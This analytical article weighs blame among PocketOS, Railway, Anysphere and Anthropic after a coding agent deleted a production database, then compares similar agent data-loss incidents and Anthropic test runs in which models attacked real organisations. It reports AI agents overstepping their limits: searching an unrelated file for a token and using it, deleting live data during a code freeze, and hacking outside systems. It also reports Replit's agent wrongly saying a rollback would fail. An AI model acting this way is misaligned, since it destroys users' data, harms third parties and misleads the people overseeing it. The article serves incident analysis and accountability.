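The loss depended on five things. The agent chose the deletion, found a working token and ran the command without anyone blocking it. Railway carried out the command at once, and PocketOS had no recent copy of its own. If any one of these had been different, PocketOS would have lost little or nothing.

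The Daily WTF repeats the usual conclusion of disaster investigations that no single person, tool or vendor is ever the whole cause. Crane also writes of "systemic failures", but he attributes them to the products of two vendors. A list of causes isn't enough to decide who deserves blame, because some causes were much easier to change than others.

| Company | A step that would have helped | What the company had to know | Who would have benefited |
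|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Make a daily copy of the database under a separate account | That a host can lose or delete data | PocketOS and the rental firms |
| PocketOS | Keep production tokens off any computer where an agent runs | That the token worked on production | PocketOS and the rental firms |
| Railway | Apply the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the API | That customers sometimes delete the wrong volume | Every Railway customer |
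| Anysphere | Block terminal commands in Plan Mode | That models sometimes ignore the mode's instructions | Everyone using Plan Mode |
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop when a credential fails | That the model sometimes used credentials it found | Everyone using the model, in any harness |

Railway and PocketOS were in the best position to prevent the loss. Railway's step would have required the least work for the number of people it protected, because the company had already built the delay. PocketOS's daily copy is the only step in the table that would have limited the damage whatever the other three companies did. Blocking commands in Plan Mode would have helped only if Cursor was in that mode, and training can make harmful commands rarer but can't rule them out.

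### The case against PocketOS

1. Coding agents sometimes take steps that nobody asked for, and a software company should have known this by April 2026.
2. PocketOS let an agent use a terminal on a computer that held a working production token.
3. PocketOS had no recent copy of its data outside Railway.
4. Either problem would have been cheap to fix, and rental firms depended on PocketOS to fix it.

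Several well-known programmers criticised PocketOS along these lines, including Simon Willison, who writes a blog about language models; Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer; and Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript.

The Daily WTF gives a detailed version of the argument. It notes that PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and concludes that the company must once have made copies outside the volume and then stopped. That is reasonable, but the old copy could also have been a single export that someone made for another purpose. The site also writes that PocketOS had put the token in source control, where everyone with access to the code could read it. That claim is a guess, because Crane mentions only a file.

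PocketOS's best defence is that it relied on protections its vendors advertised. On Hacker News, one commenter argued that Crane had reasonably expected Cursor to check destructive commands with ordinary code rather than leave the decision to the model. Another wrote that a customer has to trust vendors at some point, and gave the example of relying on Amazon's guarantee that stored files are durable without knowing how Amazon achieves it.

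The programmer and streamer ThePrimeagen made the related point that the industry tells users to trust agents and then blames them for failures. The two messages are compatible if the trust has clear limits, such as when a vendor tells customers to let agents edit code but keep them away from production. They conflict when a vendor advertises agents that can work unsupervised and mentions the limits mainly in its legal terms.

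This defence is fairly strong regarding the token, since Railway concedes that its form was unclear. However, Crane later accepted responsibility for having a production key on the computer.

PocketOS's defence is much weaker on backups, because Railway had warned that deleting a volume would delete them too. PocketOS could also have seen the risk without knowing anything about AI, since an employee with the same token could have deleted the volume by mistake. In the post, Crane calls the incident "a backup-architecture failure" as well as a failure by Cursor and Railway, but PocketOS decided not to keep a recent copy elsewhere.

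### The case against Railway

1. Railway knew that customers delete volumes by mistake, and had built a 48-hour delay for that reason.
2. Its staff knew that the API bypassed the delay, because an employee had explained this to a customer eleven days earlier.
3. Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents. According to Crane, it promoted its server for agents on 23 April, the day before the deletion.
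4. It could have added the delay to the API quickly, as it showed the following week.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway's answer is that the customer authorised the token and the API carried out a valid request, as other hosts' APIs do.

That answer justifies accepting the request, but not making the deletion permanent. A valid token shows that the sender has permission, but the owner may still not want that particular volume gone, which is why Railway's dashboard delayed deletions even after a logged-in administrator had confirmed them. One Hacker News commenter thought Crane considerably more at fault than Railway but still favoured a delay, because people delete things by mistake however many warnings they see, and a few extra hours of storage cost little.

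Abdelwahab describes the agent as a "next word predictor" that did what such a machine does. This also counts against his own company, because if the agent's behaviour was that predictable, Railway had as much reason as PocketOS to prepare for it. He comes close to admitting this when he writes that the assumptions behind the API "are getting stretched" by customers who come to Railway through an agent.

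Crane also complained that Railway had no published deadline for telling customers whether deleted data could be recovered. This did not cause the deletion, but the long wait for an answer made the weekend worse for PocketOS and the rental firms.

PocketOS's notice to its customers put too much blame on others by describing the deletion as an infrastructure incident at a service provider. A commenter in another copy of the Hacker News discussion called this wrong because PocketOS's own tooling had started the outage. The request did come from PocketOS's tooling, but the notice was right that the provider's infrastructure turned one bad request into a loss that PocketOS could not undo.

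### The case against Cursor

1. Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" capable of destroying production environments.
2. The agent ran a command of exactly this kind, and nothing stopped it.
3. A company that sells protection deserves blame if customers rely on it and it fails in ordinary use.

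A harness can hold a command until a person approves it, without judging whether it is safe, and Cursor offered that setting in the spring of 2026. The usual reply is that no harness can guarantee that every command is safe, and one Hacker News commenter thought it impossible for Cursor to control every action a model takes. That is true only if the harness has to judge the safety of each command itself.

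The second premise is therefore uncertain. If PocketOS had set Cursor to run everything automatically, the protection was off, so it didn't fail. If Cursor was in Plan Mode, as Crane says, the case against Cursor is much stronger, because he had been led to expect that the mode was read-only and Cursor's staff knew it wasn't.

The Daily WTF defends Cursor, arguing that the company's documentation explicitly says Cursor asks for approval before an agent uses another company's tools, unless the user has added them to a list of trusted tools. The site suggests that the PocketOS team had turned such protections off, but nobody has published the team's settings. The approval rule would not have applied anyway, because the agent sent its request from the terminal and not through Railway's tools for agents.

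Cursor also says only that its guardrails "can" stop a command, so it doesn't promise that they will stop every one. A programmer might notice the difference, but the sentence would reassure most customers.

### The case against Anthropic

1. Anthropic trained the model that generated the delete command.
2. It knew from its own tests that the model sometimes used credentials it had found and destroyed work without permission.
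3. It sold the model for use in coding agents anyway.

In Anthropic's defence, the company published those findings in February and warns customers in its contracts that models make mistakes. It also could not see PocketOS's computer, tokens or approval settings. Anysphere decided how Cursor would run the model, and PocketOS chose where to run Cursor.

Publishing a fault is better than hiding it, but the warning probably didn't reach the people who needed it. Anthropic put the findings in a long technical report. Anysphere had good reason to read the report, but a small company choosing a model from Cursor's menu probably wouldn't have read it. Disclosure also doesn't fix the fault. Of the four companies, only Anthropic can make the model less likely to use a stray credential, which would protect users whose other safeguards have failed.

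Crane wrote that he would address the responsibility of the model's maker separately, and that for the time being he wanted readers to see a failure by Cursor and Railway. Tom's Hardware reported that he blamed Railway's architecture more than the agent, although in the article's headline the agent "goes rogue".

On the public evidence, PocketOS and Railway deserve most of the blame, because each could have protected the data in an easy, well-known way. Anthropic deserves less, because it could only have lowered the chance of the deletion. Cursor's share could be large or small, depending on the unpublished settings.

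### The phrase "rogue AI"

Cooper called the agent a "rogue AI", and Abdelwahab compared the incident to a television plot in which an AI "goes rogue" and deletes a company's code. A person who goes rogue knows what their employer wants and does something else for their own reasons. Applied to an AI agent, the phrase suggests the agent had aims that conflicted with its user's.

The evidence does not support that reading. By Crane's account, the agent was trying to fix a credential problem in staging, which was part of its task. No one has identified any other goal that deleting the production database would have served. The agent admitted the deletion when Crane asked about it, and there is no report that it tried to hide anything. Abdelwahab, who describes the incident more carefully, also describes a mistake. He writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that the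 interpretation can drift.

However, "mistake" alone is too mild. The agent had no token for this job, so it searched an unrelated file for one and used it to delete a volume without checking what the volume held. A person who did this would be reckless in the everyday sense of taking a serious risk without bothering to check. In law, recklessness often also requires awareness of the risk, and nothing public shows what the model had recognised before it acted. A harsher word would be fair if the transcript contained reasoning that identified the volume as production before the agent went ahead.

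Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, uses PocketOS as the main example of how talk of rogue agents draws attention away from the people who set them up. Brinsa writes that the agent broke its written rules but "never exceeded the access it had been handed". The claim about access is a useful correction to the headlines, because the token did allow the deletion. But "handed" is disputed, since Crane says that the agent found the token and that nobody gave it one. The claim about broken rules is also too simple, because the only rule about destructive commands that Crane quotes was about git.

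### How two databases classify the incident

The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists the deletion as Incident 1469 and gives each party a role:

- PocketOS and Crane are deployers, meaning that they put the AI system to use.
- Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic are developers.
- PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses are the harmed parties.
- Railway's API and its volumes are "implicated systems", along with Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6.

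These roles describe what each party did with the AI system, not how much blame it deserves. PocketOS is correctly listed as both deployer and victim. The page does not list Railway as a company, presumably because Railway neither built nor used the agent. Someone using these roles to count incidents by company would find this one under PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic but could miss it under Railway, even though Railway made one of the main changes that followed.

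The OECD monitor classes the deletion as an incident, in which harm has happened, rather than a hazard, in which it could happen. It lists economic and reputational harm to businesses and consumers. The reason given is that the agent's "autonomous decision" directly harmed the company and its customers. This explanation covers one cause but omits the token, the missing delay and the old backup. The monitor's entry is AI-generated and contains at least one error. It lists the industry as real estate, perhaps because of the word "rental".

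### What the contracts provide

All three vendors' terms put most of the risk of such a loss on the customer, though some terms apply more directly to PocketOS than others.

Anysphere's *Terms of Service* have the clearest clause, under which a user who turns on automatic code execution accepts "all risks", including data loss and system outages. Users also accept the risk of relying on any model output. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates the warnings about model errors to June 2025. ConductAtlas, which summarises companies' terms, describes a version effective from 13 January 2026 that also made users responsible for acting on the model's suggestions. PocketOS therefore probably accepted that responsibility before the deletion, unless it had negotiated a separate agreement.

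The clause on automatic execution applies only to users who enabled the feature. If the command ran because Cursor ignored PocketOS's settings, Anysphere would have to rely on its more general disclaimers. The unpublished approval settings could therefore matter in a legal dispute as well as in the argument about blame.

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, last updated in January 2026, makes customers responsible for their own backups and tells them not to keep their data only on Railway. It is unknown whether PocketOS was on an enterprise plan. If it was on an ordinary plan, Railway's *Terms of Service* applied. Railway's summary of those terms lists a cap on damages, compulsory arbitration, a ban on class actions, and the customer's responsibility for the security of its credentials.

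Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must decide where a person should review the model's output. But PocketOS reached the model through Cursor, so Anthropic's customer was probably Anysphere. If so, the terms would not limit a claim by PocketOS, but PocketOS would also have no contract with Anthropic to rely on. It would have to persuade a court that Anthropic owed it a duty of care.

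| Terms | Risk placed on the customer | Limit on what the vendor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | Model errors, and anything that automatically executed code does | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Railway, enterprise | Making backups, and everything its authorised users do | Twelve months' fees, with nothing for the loss or recovery of data |
| Anthropic, commercial | Judging outputs and arranging human review | Twelve months' fees, with nothing for lost data |

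These limits are low compared with the harm that losing a database can cause. If PocketOS had paid Anysphere $200 a month (an invented figure), it could recover at most $1,200, however much the outage cost. Anthropic's consumer terms, which cover different products, go further than its commercial terms by defining "Actions" that the service takes on a user's behalf and making the user responsible for all of them.

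The liability limits in Railway's enterprise agreement do not apply to gross negligence (an extreme lack of care), fraud or wilful misconduct. PocketOS could argue that Railway knew the API skipped the delay and invited agents to use the platform anyway. Railway could answer that its documentation called the deletion permanent, that other hosts do the same, and that it recovered the data in two days. PocketOS would have difficulty winning this argument.

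The downtime credits in the same agreement wouldn't have helped much. April has 720 hours, so even 30 hours without service would leave availability at 95.8%. That earns a credit of 25% of the monthly fee, if the customer reports the outage within 72 hours. Railway could also refuse the credit, because credits cover only defects in Railway's service and the API had carried out a valid command.

The rental firms had the least control over what happened, since they had chosen neither the agent nor the hosting company. Crane writes that they had no idea such a failure was possible. Their most direct claim would be against PocketOS, and its strength would depend on their contracts with the company.

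### Whether PocketOS made a legal claim

PocketOS contacted lawyers, but there is no public sign that a lawsuit followed. The recovery removed most of the loss the company could have claimed for. The remaining losses were a weekend of work and any refunds or lost customers, for which PocketOS has not published a figure.

The absence of a court case doesn't prove there was no dispute, because arbitration and settlements are normally private. PocketOS also still has time to act, because Anysphere's current terms give customers one year to bring a claim under federal law. In this case, that year would end on 24 April 2027.

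### The law on damage by AI agents in 2026

American law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can be sued, so a claim has to be against a company or a human being. Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody could yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company's systems without being told to. The question had become urgent because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

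The PocketOS case is legally simpler in one way, because PocketOS had agreed to terms with Anysphere and Railway, whereas the companies whose systems those models entered had no part in the tests. A court would probably start with PocketOS's contracts and would not need a new legal theory about autonomous agents to decide most of the case.

Hacking law fits the deletion badly. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert to clients, discusses whether a company could face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, when the actor is an AI agent. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in the autumn that such laws are poorly suited to agents because the act requires a person to access a computer intentionally, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. No person is known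 to have intended the deletion at PocketOS, and the token belonged to the company that suffered the loss.

Consumer protection law could matter more, especially for Cursor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it at the national level, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September that people should stop describing AI tools as if they were human. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That argument is hard to apply to PocketOS because nobody told the agent to delete anything.

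Two earlier FTC cases give a better idea of how the agency might approach an incident like this one. Brinsa contrasts the case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, with the case against DoNotPay, which the FTC accused of deceiving customers about what its AI could do. Ferguson opposed the first case, which the FTC dropped in December 2025, and supported the second. Under that approach, Anysphere could be liable if it had misled customers about the protection that Plan Mode or its guardrails gave them, but not merely because its product can run a destructive command.

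Brinsa stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law and that any case would depend on its facts. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls, the handling of consumers' data and agents that escaped test environments. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. PocketOS and Anysphere would need the same records to settle how much Cursor was to blame.

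## Other cases of AI agents destroying data, 2025–2026

Coding agents destroyed live systems or working files in several other cases between July 2025 and September 2026. Five have enough public detail to compare with PocketOS. In each, the agent apparently already had the access it used, whereas PocketOS's agent, by Crane's account, searched for it. As with PocketOS, most of the facts come from the people who suffered the losses.

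### Replit's agent and Jason Lemkin's database, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing it to an agent. The agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Lemkin reported the deletion on X on 18 July 2025. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

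Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. The agent therefore probably reached the live data through its normal connection to the project.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin started the rollback himself. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

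Masad also promised a planning-only mode that would let users work with the agent without risking live code. Crane expected the same protection from Cursor's Plan Mode nine months later.

### Kiro and the AWS outage, December 2025

In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages and that engineers had let the agent work without intervening.

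Amazon replied in February that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It confirmed an interruption but said that only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, had stopped working, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It added that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes the company calling the claim of a second outage "entirely false".

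The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. According to a report by The Verge, which Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reproduces in part, Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it changes anything. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. Those permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but might have tried a smaller repair first.

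Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, which makes their version hard to check. Neither side mentions lost data, so as far as anyone has reported, the incident destroyed a system but not a database. The reported repair still closely resembles the one at PocketOS.

### Claude Code and DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online data courses. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), is the most detailed of the five.

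The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. Terraform lists the real resources it manages in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform runs as if no resources exist yet. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on the list, so it can be harmless or disastrous depending on which state file is in place.

1. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform set-up that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate.
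2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform began creating duplicates of infrastructure that already existed. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. Grigorev didn't notice.
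5. The agent wrote that it would use "terraform destroy" because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found that logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its automatic snapshots disappeared too, which Grigorev had not expected.

Around midnight he upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and got an answer in about 40 minutes. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Like PocketOS, he depended on a copy that the hosting company held and that he couldn't check. But he could buy a support plan with a one-hour response time, while Crane was still waiting for a clear answer after 30 hours.

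The missing state file led to unwanted duplicates, and the deletion became destructive when the old file was restored. Fortune (2026) gives only half of this cause, attributing the deletion to a set-up mistake on the new laptop that led the software to misidentify what was safe to delete.

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

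### Claude Opus 5 and a live Supabase database, July 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the next case to 28 July 2026, when a Reddit user was reworking some pages on a personal website with Claude Opus 5. The user had connected the agent directly to the site's live Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure (Antipov, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, 2026).

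The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing such changes. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma empty a disposable "shadow database" and replay all the previous changes in it. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database. Prisma does this at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. The command was "prisma migrate diff", which sounds like a comparison, so a person approving it could easily have missed the danger.

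The mistake affected data in all 22 tables, including almost 130 software tool entries and the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared completely because the old files that Prisma replayed did not describe them. The developer recovered some of the data from backups and rebuilt much of the rest from other sources. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, this one stopped and reported the damage without being asked.

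Madden, who writes for Prisma's maker, argues that such losses are "tool failures" rather than agent failures. The argument is persuasive for the shadow database, since a tool that empties databases should first check what they contain. Prisma 8 no longer needs a shadow database, though the article promotes that version. The tool's design also does not explain why the agent supplied the wrong address.

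### The reported deletion of 48,218 files, September 2026

The evidence is weakest for the September case, since it comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (25 September) therefore said that Claude Code had "allegedly" deleted the files in 103 seconds.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest account. A developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was to copy the files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It completed ten of the eleven tasks without trouble, and the last was to rebuild a test folder called "mirror".

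The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that redirect to other folders, in this case the developer's live files. While clearing the mirror, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted their contents. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

The deletion also damaged the project's git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that commenters criticised the developer for having no remote backup. None of these accounts mentions a recovery. The explanation is technically plausible and the numbers are roughly consistent, but nobody else has published a check of the files or the session.

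### What recurs and what sets PocketOS apart

| Case | Was the agent given the access? | Was there an explicit prohibition? | Did it confuse environments? | Could the user reverse the step? | Did an independent copy exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No, it found a token in an unrelated file, according to Crane | Partly: one rule banned guessing and another covered git commands | Yes, by the agent's own account | No, but Railway recovered the data | Yes, but three months old |
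| Replit | Yes, apparently through the platform | Yes, a code freeze | Probably | Yes, with a rollback | None reported |
| Kiro | Yes, but more than its operator expected | None reported | None reported | Unclear; service returned after 13 hours | No data loss reported |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes | Partly: it was to delete only duplicates | Yes, through an old state file | No, but AWS restored a snapshot | None that Grigorev could use |
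| Opus 5 and Supabase | Yes | None reported | Yes | Only partly, from backups and other sources | Partial backups |
| 48,218 files | Yes | Yes, it was to leave the originals alone | Yes, through junctions | Unknown | None reported |

In four of these cases, the command did not show what it would destroy. The PocketOS request contained a volume ID, "terraform destroy" depended on a state file, Prisma followed a database address, and the September agent followed junctions. The same problem has caused smaller incidents. In November 2025, according to Docker, Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named "~" and then tried to delete it. The terminal reads "~" as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the user's own files.

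This weakens the case for relying on human approval. Grigorev was following the session and had already stopped one suspicious command. He still let the destructive one run because the agent's reason sounded sensible and he too believed that only duplicates would be deleted. A person approving PocketOS's request would have had even less information.

Explicit prohibitions failed for different reasons. Lemkin's freeze covered every change, so the agent violated it by deleting his database, whichever database it thought it was using. The developer in September had told the agent only to leave the originals alone, and the agent may have been trying to obey when it mistook them for part of the copy. A stricter rule would have helped little there, because the agent would have applied it to the wrong files. At PocketOS, a clear rule could at least have prohibited the agent from searching for a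 token.

Backups also tended to disappear with the data, as happened to PocketOS's volume backups, Grigorev's snapshots and the versions stored in the September developer's git repository. In all three cases, the supposed second copy depended on the original. Grigorev and Crane recovered their data from other copies they had not known they could rely on.

PocketOS differs most clearly from the other five cases in that its agent used a token it had found. In those cases, the owner could have prevented the loss by not connecting the agent to live data or by giving it fewer permissions. Crane believed he had not given the agent this access, so he would have had to search his own files for forgotten credentials to know what to change. The Kiro case is the most similar, since the operator apparently did not know how far the agent's permissions reached, but nobody reports that Kiro searched for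 more permissions.

The evidence for this difference is Crane's account, although Railway's description of the token is consistent with it. If Crane is right, the agent did more than make a mistake with access it already had.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's security tests in 2026 led to a different kind of damage when an accidental internet connection let its models reach real organisations. The connection was in a set-up built by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden information. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, and in every run the models had been told that they were in a simulation.

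In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September and wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' statements. By then it had rerun parts of the sessions with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised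 that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic identified two problems. The first, which it calls biased reasoning, is interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing. The second, which it calls recklessness, is pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

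The PocketOS deletion was also reckless, at least in the everyday sense of the word. In both cases, a model pursued a narrow task, relied on a convenient assumption about its surroundings and used access that nobody had intended it to have. Ordinary safeguards had also failed, since the testing partner's network was open and Railway's API deleted data without a delay. In the testing case, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and nothing public suggests either at PocketOS.

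It is not known whether biased reasoning played a part at PocketOS. Anthropic's reversal is another reason not to treat the agent's written explanation as proof of what it believed. The agent may have held a false belief or settled on the assumption that let it finish the repair. Anthropic was able to investigate this question in its own tests because it had the complete sessions.

The tests also differ greatly from the PocketOS case. Anthropic had asked the models to break into something, and had deliberately run them without the safeguards against hacking that customers' versions have. The models harmed strangers, while PocketOS's agent deleted its own user's data during routine work. Anthropic considers the behaviour in the tests unlikely in ordinary use. That is a reasonable view of break-ins, but the PocketOS deletion suggests that milder recklessness does occur in ordinary use and can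 still do serious damage.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so accidental connections do not explain every incident of this kind.

### What incident counts can show

No general rule requires users to report data deleted by an agent. The best-known cases reached the press because someone chose to post about them, and many others remain on vendors' forums. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* lists three separate reports of lost work from Claude Code's issue tracker, dated between 25 April and 8 May 2026. The first dates from the day Crane published his much more widely read post.

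Four of the six cases in the table involve Claude models, but this does not show that Claude destroys data more often than its competitors. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reported losing about 240 gigabytes. Another user reported in *Critical Bug Report* that Google's Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wiped a Supabase database while trying to reset a password. These losses may be as serious as some in the table, but they got far less attention. Claude's share of the famous cases could reflect how many people use it for coding, how journalists choose stories, or a real difference between models.

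Journalists have an obvious reason to prefer cases with a striking transcript. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked to score the catastrophe, gave it 95 out of 100. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) takes its headline from the message in which Claude Code told the developer about the deleted files, and Antipov's headline also quotes an agent's admission. The PocketOS case had a "confession". When an agent deletes a folder and reports success, journalists have no admission to quote, and the user may not notice the loss for months. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often agents admit the damage.

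Some reports also blame the wrong program. One developer who had accused Claude Code of repeatedly discarding unsaved work later traced the problem to their own tool, which reset the folder at regular intervals.

Incident databases inherit these problems and can add errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says Grigorev lost the data, although the entry is dated eight days after AWS restored it. Both descriptions are AI-generated, as is OECD's entry on PocketOS, which also lists a significant loss. A researcher who relied on these entries would count three lasting losses, although the owners report no lasting loss in any of these cases.

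Dates and definitions also make the incidents hard to count. One of the three reports in the AI Incident Database's record of the Supabase case places it in early August, although Antipov and Madden had both written about it on 30 July, so someone combining several lists could count it twice. The AWS outages count as two incidents if the researcher accepts the employees' account, one if the researcher rejects only the second outage, and none if the researcher also follows Amazon in attributing the first to user error. Each entry also counts the same whether the agent emptied a hobby website or stopped a company's customers from working.

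Even if every report were accurate, a growing number of reports could mean that agents had become more likely to destroy data, that more people were using agents, or that journalists were looking for similar stories after the PocketOS incident.

Counts are more useful as a minimum, once someone has removed duplicates and false reports. Individual reports also show how losses happen. One well-described case is enough to show that a tool empties a database without confirmation, or that deleting the original also deletes its snapshots, and the maker can fix that without knowing how common it is. Replit and Prisma both made product changes that addressed a specific failure.

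Anthropic's search for break-ins did not depend on people volunteering reports. After finding the fourth incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result isn't a rate for ordinary use, since the transcripts came from Anthropic's own testing and training and many of them probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. But a similar search for deletions would find losses that no user had posted about.
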